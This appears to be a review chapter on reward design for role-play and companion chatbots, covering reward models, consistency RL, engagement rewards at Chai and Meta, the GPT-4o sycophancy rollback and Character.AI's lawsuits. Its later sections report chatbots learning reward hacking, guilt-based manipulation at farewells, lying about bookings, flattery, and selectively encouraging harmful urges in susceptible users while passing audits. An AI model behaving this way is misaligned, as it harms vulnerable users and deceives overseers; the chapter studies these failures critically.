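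The experiments fit this arithmetic. Training on neighbor pairs did not converge reliably. With full pairs, performance improved steadily for two passes through the data and declined slightly in the third. With best/worst pairs, it improved early and then fluctuated. Both methods worked better when the researchers removed uncertain labels, and better still when they added back some of the removed examples after several experts had agreed on the best and worst replies.

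The final model trained on about 205,000 pairs from the rankings, about 50,000 samples from public role-play datasets, and 106,500 general preference pairs. Its 88% therefore can't be credited to the rankings alone. All three pairing methods start from rankings, so comparing them doesn't show that rankings work better than scores.

### A gain of 17.7 points

The paper reports that RoleRM beats the best open model by "over 24%" on average. This is a relative gain. RoleRM scores 88.3%, which is 17.7 percentage points, or about 25%, above InternLM2's 70.6%. The share of wrong choices falls by a larger proportion, about 60%, from 29.4% to 11.7%.

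Chance can't explain a gap this large, but RoleRM had an advantage because its training data closely resembled the test. Its annotators ranked replies by the same seven capabilities that define the benchmark. The training and test items are different, but many come from the same four datasets. For the 50,000 public samples, the researchers generated alternatives to compare with the original dialogue, much as they did for the test. RoleRM may therefore have partly learned to recognize lines that came from published fiction, a problem that also affected StoryReward. Ding and colleagues don't say whether any annotators worked on both sets.

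The result shows that an eight-billion-parameter model can learn this team's standard of good role play and apply it far better than general reward models do. Users may not share that standard. Testing RoleRM on the volunteers' ratings from Zhu and colleagues would help find out, because those volunteers rated their own conversations.

### Training characters against a reward

On their project page, Ding and colleagues call general reward models unreliable as optimization targets for role play, but they don't report training a policy against RoleRM. Four of these researchers later co-wrote *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses an LLM judge as the reward instead. The judge gave high scores to stock gestures and phrases that would suit almost any character. GRPO then reinforced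 them because it rewards every token in a successful reply equally.

Adding structured reasoning and GRPO raised the average score of three small models on CoSER, a role-play benchmark. However, character fidelity fell from 35.7 to 34.6 for one model and from 37.4 to 34.5 for another. The researchers then changed the update instead of the reward. They measured how much the character profile affected the model's uncertainty about each token, and gave strongly affected tokens more weight in successful replies and less in unsuccessful ones. This raised the two fidelity scores to 39.3 and 37.5. For the third model, fidelity was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

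Other teams have trained policies against reward models made for role play. *ChARM* (2025) used one to supply preferences for DPO. In *HER* (2026), Du, Wang and colleagues used a generative reward model that compares each new reply with one from a frozen copy of the starting model. A reply earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. They used separate data for the reward model, the policy and the evaluation. The language model that labeled the comparisons agreed with experts 80.5% of the time. They report gains of 30% and 15% on two benchmarks over the original Qwen3-32B, but these include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

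In *R4*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier role-play reward model, CharacterRM, agreed with people much better about main characters (0.87) than minor ones (0.61). They suggest that reward models rely on what they learned about famous characters in pretraining, which would make them less reliable for characters that users invent. Their own reward model looks up information about a character before judging. It matched human preferences on 87% of 1,000 held-out pairs, though some of its training labels came from the same annotation effort as the test. They then used it to train a role-play model.

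### Scoring a whole session

RoleRM takes the earlier conversation as input but scores only the latest reply. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a character who answers every message from a distressed user with a question. Each question looks attentive, so a judge that scores one reply at a time may reward them all, even though the habit feels mechanical after ten turns.

To test this, three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models in eight roles and rated the models. The researchers' LLM judge read whole sessions between each model and a simulated user. On interactive ability, it ranked pairs of models in the same order as the annotators 83% of the time. When it scored single turns instead, agreement fell to 20%, well below chance. On contextual coherence the difference was much smaller, 73% against 63%. Five models make only ten pairs, so the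 difference on coherence could easily be luck, but the drop on interactive ability is good evidence that turn-level scores can mislead.

Labeling whole sessions takes people a long time. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), annotators needed about an hour for each sample of a long simulated story. RoleRM's rankings are based on roughly 35,000 sessions. At an hour each, judging that many would take one person more than 17 years of full-time work.

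Zhang and colleagues therefore used their LLM judge as the reward. In one version, the policy plays several complete sessions from the same starting point, and GRPO-style updates favor the sessions with above-average scores. Every reply in a session receives the same credit, so a weak reply in a good session is reinforced too. The table shows the average ratings that the judge and people gave a 32-billion-parameter model.

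| Training | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.16 | 3.32 |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for each turn | 4.30 | 3.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for each session | 4.46 | 3.35 |

The session reward did improve people's rating of interactive ability, from 3.21 to 3.39, while the turn-level reward left it at 3.20. But people's rating of human-likeness fell from 3.31 to 3.25, even as the judge's rose from 4.13 to 4.50. Scoring whole sessions let the judge reward behavior that develops over many turns, but the policy still improved more by the judge's ratings than by people's.

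## Rewarding a character for staying consistent

The judges in the previous section scored many qualities of role play, from tension to memory, but a narrower reward scores only whether a character stays consistent with its description. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on such a reward in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Their models played a student, a therapy patient and someone chatting with a stranger, all of them simulated users rather than fictional characters. Developers use simulated users to train and test AI tutors and counselors, and inconsistent ones are of little use. For example, a simulated patient with depression may cheer up after one kind message, and a simulated student may adopt whatever learning style the tutor finds easiest.

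### Three measures

All three measures use an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B. Its output, J, is 1 if it labels two things consistent and 0 if it labels them contradictory.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the character's lines, r₁ to r_T, with the description P:

C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r_t).

In one sample conversation, Ethan's description is of a brewery's sustainability coordinator who grew up in Wisconsin. His first line places his childhood in the Pacific Northwest and gives him a job in search and rescue, so the line scores 0.

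Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the character's own earlier lines:

C = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the sum over t ≥ 2 and the minimum over all i < t.

Because of the minimum, a single conflict is enough to fail a line. If a student character praises group work and later claims to have always hated it, the later line would fail, even if the character's description doesn't mention group work.

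Q&A consistency tests whether the character's beliefs stay stable. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions based on the character's description, and the model playing the character answers them as the conversation proceeds. The score is the share of answers that match the description. For example, a patient with social anxiety should not start answering that he enjoys large parties. However, each question comes with the description, so the model can look up the right answer even after contradicting it in the conversation.

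### An innkeeper's five lines

Suppose a description reads: "Berta keeps an inn in the mountains. She has never seen the sea. She trusts nobody, and she is hiding a deserter in her attic." The player is a soldier searching for the deserter. The table shows how a literal-minded judge might score five of Berta's lines.

| Situation | Berta's line | Against the description | Against earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
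| He asks about her travels | "I've never seen the sea." | 1 | – |
| He asks who is upstairs | "There's nobody in the attic." | 0 | 1 |
| He mentions his old ship | "My father took me sailing every summer." | 0 | 0 |
| He offers to pay double | "I keep an inn in the mountains, and I trust nobody." | 1 | 1 |
| He has saved her grandson from a fire | "I trust you now." | 0 | 0 |

Berta scores 0.4 for prompt-to-line consistency and 0.5 for line-to-line consistency, although only the sailing line is a mistake. The scene depends on her lie about the attic, and her last line is its turning point. Her fourth line is the dullest, but she would score 1.0 on both measures if she only repeated that line.

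The Q&A measure handles the lie better because the model answers its questions outside the scene. Suppose the five questions cover Berta's trade, the inn's location, the sea, whom she trusts and who is in the attic. The lie doesn't lower the score as long as the model still answers "a deserter" to the last question. If the model's answer about the sea changes from the sailing line onward, and its answer about trust changes at the last line, the score is (5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3)/25 = 0.84. The measure can therefore distinguish a lie from a forgotten fact, but it still counts a change of heart as an error.

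The prompt-to-line judge is especially likely to misjudge a lie. It is instructed to consider the intention behind a line, but it receives each line without the conversation, so its input wouldn't show that a soldier had asked the question. The missing conversation also helped Ethan. His first two lines failed, but three more about his work at the invented non-profit passed because each sounded like something an environmentalist might say.

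Recitation also scores well in the real samples. A character called Anaís, a social work student who likes to cook, scored 1.0 for five lines that nearly all repeat her passion for connecting people through food. Another character, from West Virginia, began copying her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth. The prompt-to-line judge rejected the sentence each time, but the copies agree with one another, so they would lose little on the line-to-line measure. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this effect explains why line-to-line scores rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line scores fell.

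Character development, unlike inconsistency, has a cause within the story. Berta's new trust follows from the fire, whereas nothing explains her summers at sea. To tell them apart, a judge would need the whole conversation and a character description that changes with events. It would also have to decide whether a cause is sufficient, a literary judgement on which readers may differ. A policy could exploit a lenient judge by inventing a reason for every lapse. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring against fixed descriptions may penalize justified changes. This matters less for a simulated patient who must stay depressed while a trainee practices than for a character in a story.

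### From verdicts to training

Training goes through four steps.

1. Three small models play both sides of conversations of 10 to 60 lines, and Llama-3.1-8B learns to imitate the lines they produced.
2. The trained copy plays the student, patient or chat partner against a fixed model.
3. The judge compares each reply with the description, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 for every turn.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

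PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The advantage A is the actual reward minus the prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 and a reply earns 1, then A = 0.4 (ignoring rewards from later turns), and the update makes that reply more likely. To keep each update small, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, and clip holds it within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the policy gains nothing from raising a good reply's probability by more than 20% in one round. GRPO uses a group's average reward in place of the critic.

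The researchers used only prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They considered it closest to human intuition, and it needs less computation than the other two. The table gives prompt-to-line scores before and after training. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from existing lines labeled good or bad, without generating new ones.

| Character | Untrained | Imitation (SFT) | KTO | PPO |
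|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

According to the abstract, the method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. The closest figure to this is the 58.5% rise in the chat partner's score. The improvement is larger when measured by the share of inconsistent lines, which fell from 38% to 2% for the chat partner, from 18% to under 1% for the student, and from 34% to 10% for the patient.

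Imitation did as well as PPO for the chat partner, so the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the student and the patient. Using a larger model isn't enough to keep the patient consistent. Two larger untrained models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, scored 0.97 and 0.99 as chat partners but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training makes models cheerful, which conflicts with playing someone who is depressed.

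These scores cover 40 new conversations with ten existing personas and come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so PPO was bound to do well on them if it worked at all. The paper gives no scores after training for the other two measures. It says human evaluation supports the gains but gives no figures.

### The judge against people

Thirty people rated sample lines from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or above as consistent. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average (κ = 0.55), while people agreed with one another 73% of the time (κ = 0.30). The paper's main text gives lower kappas of 0.40 and 0.06 for the same comparison. In both versions, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with one another. This is possible if the researchers compared the judge with the raters' majority, which is steadier than any single rater.

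The Q&A consistency result for chat can't be right as printed, because the reported figures are 49.6% agreement and a κ of 0.504. κ corrects agreement for chance, which can only lower it, so the two figures must describe different comparisons.

The sample verdicts also contain errors. A student character described as connecting ideas across subjects has five lines linking Homer to Greek tragedy and philosophy. The judge explains that all five lines fit the description but then marks three as contradictions, so the student scores 0.4 instead of 1.0. Random errors like these matter less in training than a systematic error, such as passing any line that restates the description, which would teach the policy to recite the description.

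### The same reward for characters from novels

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the method for characters from novels. On a 100-point version of prompt-to-line consistency, the resulting reinforcement-learning model fell from 86 in 10-turn conversations to 74 in 60-turn ones, while a model trained by imitation fell from 82 to 60. But the reinforcement-learning model lost more on new characters from familiar genres (0.15 against 0.08 on a five-point scale), so some of what it learned may have been specific to the characters in training.

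These results come from single training runs by Xu and colleagues, who propose a rival method. In it, a model that sees a 2,000-token profile teaches a copy of itself that sees only a 100-token summary. The copy's score fell only from 88 to 83. Xu and colleagues object to reinforcement learning because it needs a reward for something as subjective as staying in character. Their method does use an LLM judge to discard out-of-character dialogues before training, but removing this filter lowered the results only slightly.

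### PersonaGym's five dimensions

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests a wider range of behavior. A language model reads a persona, picks suitable settings, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, from a list of 150, and writes questions for the character to answer in them. Two LLM judges then score each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for every score.

| Dimension | What earns a high score |
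|---|---|
| Expected action | Doing what such a person would do in the situation |
| Action justification | Explaining an action in a way that suits the character |
| Linguistic habits | Using fitting vocabulary, tone and sentence structure |
| Persona consistency | Keeping to the described traits when asked about them directly |
| Toxicity control | Answering provocative questions without toxic language |

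Toxicity control rewards clean language whoever the character is, which suits a schoolteacher better than a villain.

Across 200 personas and 10,000 questions, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.51, while GPT-4.1 and the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B both averaged 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily play personas better. The scores may also be too close to the maximum to separate good models, and none of these models is recent. Claude 3 Haiku came last at 3.64, largely because it often refused to play a character.

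Five people used the same rubric to score answers by three older models. Their overall scores had an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the judges' scores, where 1 means the same order. For persona consistency alone, the correlation ranged from 0.40 for one model to 0.85 for another. When the models played a young London writer, the judges scored their language 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, but the people scored it 2, 2 and 3 because the answers lacked the polish expected of a writer.

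*Beyond Recall* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that a model can keep a persona's voice without predicting what that person would decide. Berta could sound right in every line and still hand over the deserter for no reason. The expected-action dimension addresses this only as far as the judge knows what she would do.

### Training on mathematics and playing a persona

Training that has nothing to do with characters can also affect how well a model plays them. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, by training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems.

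Their theory treats an answer as a style combined with a line of reasoning. If μ is the chance that a style leads to the right answer, the KL-penalized optimum changes its share of the output as follows:

new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ].

A reward that penalizes only wrong answers can still change a character's voice. Suppose a model uses a child's voice for half its answers, 20% of which are correct, and a textbook voice for the other half, 80% of which are correct. At β = 0.1, the child's share falls from 50% to 20%. If the child always says the problem is too hard, its accuracy μ is zero and the voice practically disappears.

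The untrained model, playing a kindergartener, was asked for the distance between two points and replied that its teacher had taught it only the numbers 1 to 10. This answer earns no reward, even though it is convincing for a small child.

The remedy, PerMix-RLVR, puts a random persona from a pool of 25, such as a chef or a Zen master, before each training problem. The reward still depends only on whether the answer is correct. The researchers tested the models with 16 other personas. The table shows stability on MATH500, a set of harder problems, calculated as accuracy under the worst persona divided by accuracy under the best.

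| Measure | Untrained | RLVR | PerMix-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Action justification | 2.59 | 2.66 | 2.53 |
| Linguistic habits | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Persona consistency | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Toxicity control | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Mean of the five | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 42.5% | 46.8% | 47.1% |
| MATH500 stability | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

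Ordinary RLVR made accuracy depend less on the persona, but it lowered scores for persona consistency and linguistic habits. It raised scores on the other three dimensions and, slightly, the mean. Compared with ordinary RLVR, PerMix-RLVR improved persona consistency by 11% and stability by 21%.

The gain in stability is clearer than the change in role play. Every PersonaGym score in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, which is consistent with two judges each giving every persona one whole-number score. If so, the drop from 3.19 to 3.06 is four points in total across 32 ratings. Assuming ratings typically vary by about a point, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the drop could easily be chance, and even the rise from 3.06 to 3.41 is uncertain.

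RLVR also reduced persona consistency less than fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions, which cut it to 2.53. Fine-tuning on solutions rewritten in a persona's voice raised it to 3.31, so personas in the training data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. The KL penalty may explain PerMix-RLVR's results. With a persona in the prompt, the reference model answers in character, so the penalty discourages the policy from dropping the character. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only tasks with checkable answers and doesn't predict the role-play results.

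The kindergartener example in the PerMix-RLVR paper is ambiguous. The PerMix-RLVR version of the child uses the distance formula and credits a friend with simplifying the answer, which the researchers consider more authentic. The ordinary RLVR version talks about toy cars and counts steps along a number line before using the Pythagorean theorem, and some readers would find that child more believable.

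### Measurable, but enjoyable?

Consistency is the easiest part of character play to measure because a judge can check it against the character's description. Checking a birthplace, for example, doesn't require deciding whether a line is funny or moving. But this works only for what the description states, and people agree less than one might expect when they judge consistency. Raters of simulated users reached a κ of 0.30, below the 0.41 among trained writers judging prose quality, though the tasks differ. PersonaGym's annotators, who had a detailed rubric, reached 0.71.

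None of these studies asked players what they enjoyed. PersonaGym's annotators scored adherence to a persona. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate their trained models' conversations, and it rated engagement at 84% for the chat partner and 50% for the patient. Without ratings from before training, these figures don't show whether the reward raised or lowered engagement.

The indirect evidence is mixed. An obvious contradiction can force a player to stop and correct the character, so removing these errors probably helps. But before training, Mistral-7B scored 0.96 as a chat partner and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.62, although the researchers found Llama's dialogue much more varied. A character who says little new has fewer chances to contradict the description. In the volunteer study described earlier, a judge with a general role-play rubric predicted people's preferences no better than chance,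 which is a reason to doubt that any fixed standard closely matches what people enjoy.

Players could settle the question by rating sessions in which a model plays the same character before and after consistency training. The sessions would need to include lies and changes of heart, because a consistent character and an interesting one are most likely to differ there.

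## Engagement as the reward: Chai, GPT-4o and Character.AI

Researchers rarely ask players what they enjoy, but chatbot companies have usage records from millions of them. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company turned its records into a reward in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They reasoned that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating and return to it more often, so this behavior could replace paid annotators' judgements.

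### How Chai turned behavior into labels

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. They then took 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and labeled that reply 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging) by what the user did next. They tried three rules:

- Under the continuation rule, a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages.
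- Under the retry rule, it gets a 0 if the user asks for a different version, and a 1 otherwise.
- Under the rating rule, it gets a 1 if the user gives it enough stars out of four. The app asks for a rating on 5% of replies.

A much smaller model, GPT-2, learned to predict the label from the recent conversation. It outputs a probability, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. When a user sends a message, GPT-J generates four replies, the reward model scores them, and the app shows the highest-scoring one.

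Suppose a player tells an innkeeper, "I should get some sleep," and the reward model scores each draft reply by the chance that at least two more messages will follow (K = 2). A draft in which the innkeeper says goodnight scores 0.15. Another, in which he asks who the man was that came looking for the player, scores 0.70, so the app shows that one. Under the continuation rule, the last replies of every conversation get a 0, even if the player stopped because the story had reached a good ending or their bus had arrived.

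Choosing among N drafts leaves GPT-J itself unchanged and can make a reply at most N times as likely, because the reply must be one of the drafts to be chosen. With four drafts, a manipulative line that GPT-J writes once in 1,000 attempts reaches users at most four times in 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can make the line more common than that.

### Longer conversations and returning users

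Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned live users to a chatbot with or without one of the reward models. Reward models trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51% under the continuation rule and 21% under the retry rule. Using ten times as much training data increased the gain by about 11 percentage points, while making the reward model ten times larger increased it by about five.

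A separate 30-day test also measured retention, the share of new users who were active on a given day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
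| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Conversation length was a poor guide to whether people came back, since the rule that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. If those are standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between the first and last rows, though it could explain the gap between the last two. The abstract says that length gains of up to 70% translate into a retention gain of over 30%, but the reward model with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

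The reward model trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than the other two did, so it isn't clear how it kept users. The paper gives only relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13% or from 2% to 2.6%. It reads as an unfinished draft, with some results still marked "X".

Star ratings helped least. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, so the ratings were more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones.

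Chai has since grown to 1.4 million daily users, according to the technology podcast Latent Space. According to VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Chai's founder, a model trained for engagement began ending its messages with questions. The evidence is weak, but the continuation rule would encourage this behavior, since a question invites an answer.

### Why people keep typing

A continuation label records only that the user sent another message. They may have been enjoying the scene, correcting a character who forgot their name, or chatting out of habit. They may also have been lonely or distressed and unable to stop.

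Suppose reply A keeps 60 of 100 users talking, and all 60 enjoy it. In reply B, the character begs the user not to leave. This keeps 70 users, of whom 40 enjoy the conversation and 30 feel guilty. The continuation rule favors B. More data would make the 60% and 70% estimates more precise, but it would not show that some of the users who stayed feel guilty.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a tactic such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. In the paper's experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye, and participants' anger and curiosity explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

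Evidence on wellbeing is mixed. In other experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, at least in the short term. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomized the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how long they used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. In either case, a company that rewards its model for time spent would reinforce heavy use.

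### Meta's characters and version 12

Meta used engagement as a goal on a larger scale, for characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of Meta's model, which started from Llama 3.1. They trained classifiers to predict user behavior, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, but found the behavior data noisy even after heavy filtering, so their main reward came from trained annotators who compared how engaging replies were. They used two of the classifiers, which predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but only to select examples for fine-tuning.

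Seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues tested after the public launch raised engagement in week-long trials. The exception was version 12, which lowered engagement among active users by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. The policy had learned to get higher scores from the reward model without engaging people more, which is reward hacking. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

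That threshold guards against a reward model that estimates engagement wrongly, but it doesn't test whether more engagement is good for anyone. The paper's main measures of response quality include length, emoji, sentiment, refusals and preachiness, but not how users felt afterward.

Engagement can mislead even as a measure of use. Meta's "depth" metric averages use only over people who used the characters. Suppose five people chat for 10 minutes a week and five for 50, an average of 30 minutes. If three of the light users leave, the average rises to about 39 minutes, although nobody chats for longer. Meta also reports "breadth", which measures how regularly people are active and would fall in this case.

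### Two percent of users

An average over all users can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users and a four-step training loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the openings of thousands of conversations, each with some background on the user.
2. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied as the chatbot.
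3. Another language model, playing the user, gave feedback on the reply.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated replies, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a booking error | To claim the booking worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
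| Advice on a risky action | Later replies, after enjoying the action | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The chatbot started with ordinary safety training and behaved well in almost all cases, but it picked up these habits within a few rounds.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only some users now rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges, and the background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do so in tests where the background didn't describe them as gullible, so other cues were enough for it to identify them.

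Being rare doesn't protect these users. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for each input depends only on the rewards for that input, and here the input includes clues about the user. A small group supplies fewer examples, which slows learning but doesn't change the optimal policy. KTO uses a different objective, but a policy trained with it can also earn more reward by treating the two groups differently.

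Behavior that targets susceptible users is also hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. At that share, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

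No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users' feedback into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. The researchers acknowledge that their setup for advice on risky actions is unrealistic. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. A companion chatbot with a long memory has a lot of information about its user.

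### The GPT-4o update

Five months after that paper, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

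OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

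A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the total reward gives weight w to thumbs ratings and 1 − w to the main signal. An honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on thumbs. Its overall lead is

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w.

At w = 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.1. If a policy was equally likely to write either reply before training, then at the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.1 it writes the honest one 73% of the time. At w = 0.4, the honest reply trails by 0.2, and the policy writes it 12% of the time. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

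OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. The new model did well on standard tests, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

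### Character.AI: what courts have and haven't established

Character.AI let people talk to characters that other users had made, and many of its users were minors. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families sued, claiming their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using Character.AI. In the best-known case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters.

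In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Setzer family's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't decide what caused Setzer's death. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. It settled several of these suits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so those cases ended without a trial verdict on whether the chatbots caused the harm.

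Little is known about the reward Character.AI's models were trained on. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes technology news, carries a summary of the company's description of its Kaiju models. It mentions "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" as part of safety and alignment work, which could mean thumbs ratings, comparisons between replies, reports of harmful content or time spent. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, Character.AI removed a link titled "About our Model Training" from the footer of its Safety Center in June 2026. Neither source shows whether the company rewarded its models for longer conversations.

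Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Every message costs money to generate, so a user who chats for longer is not necessarily worth more to a chatbot company. Advertising, which Character.AI introduced in mid-2025, ties income more closely to the time users spend.

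On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for certain other assets, including a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Both sales need approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

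Forty-two state attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data, and that the buyer is taking the other chats so users can keep their characters and histories. Chat histories can also be used to make labels like Chai's, though the announcement doesn't mention using the chats for training.

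### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
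- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

People whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game.

None of these duties restricts the training objective. An operator could reward its model for the longest possible sessions and still comply by showing a reminder every three hours. Some users will take the suggested break, so a model rewarded for continued conversation would learn to leave the reminder out. The operator would have to deliver the reminder from outside the model or exempt it from the reward.

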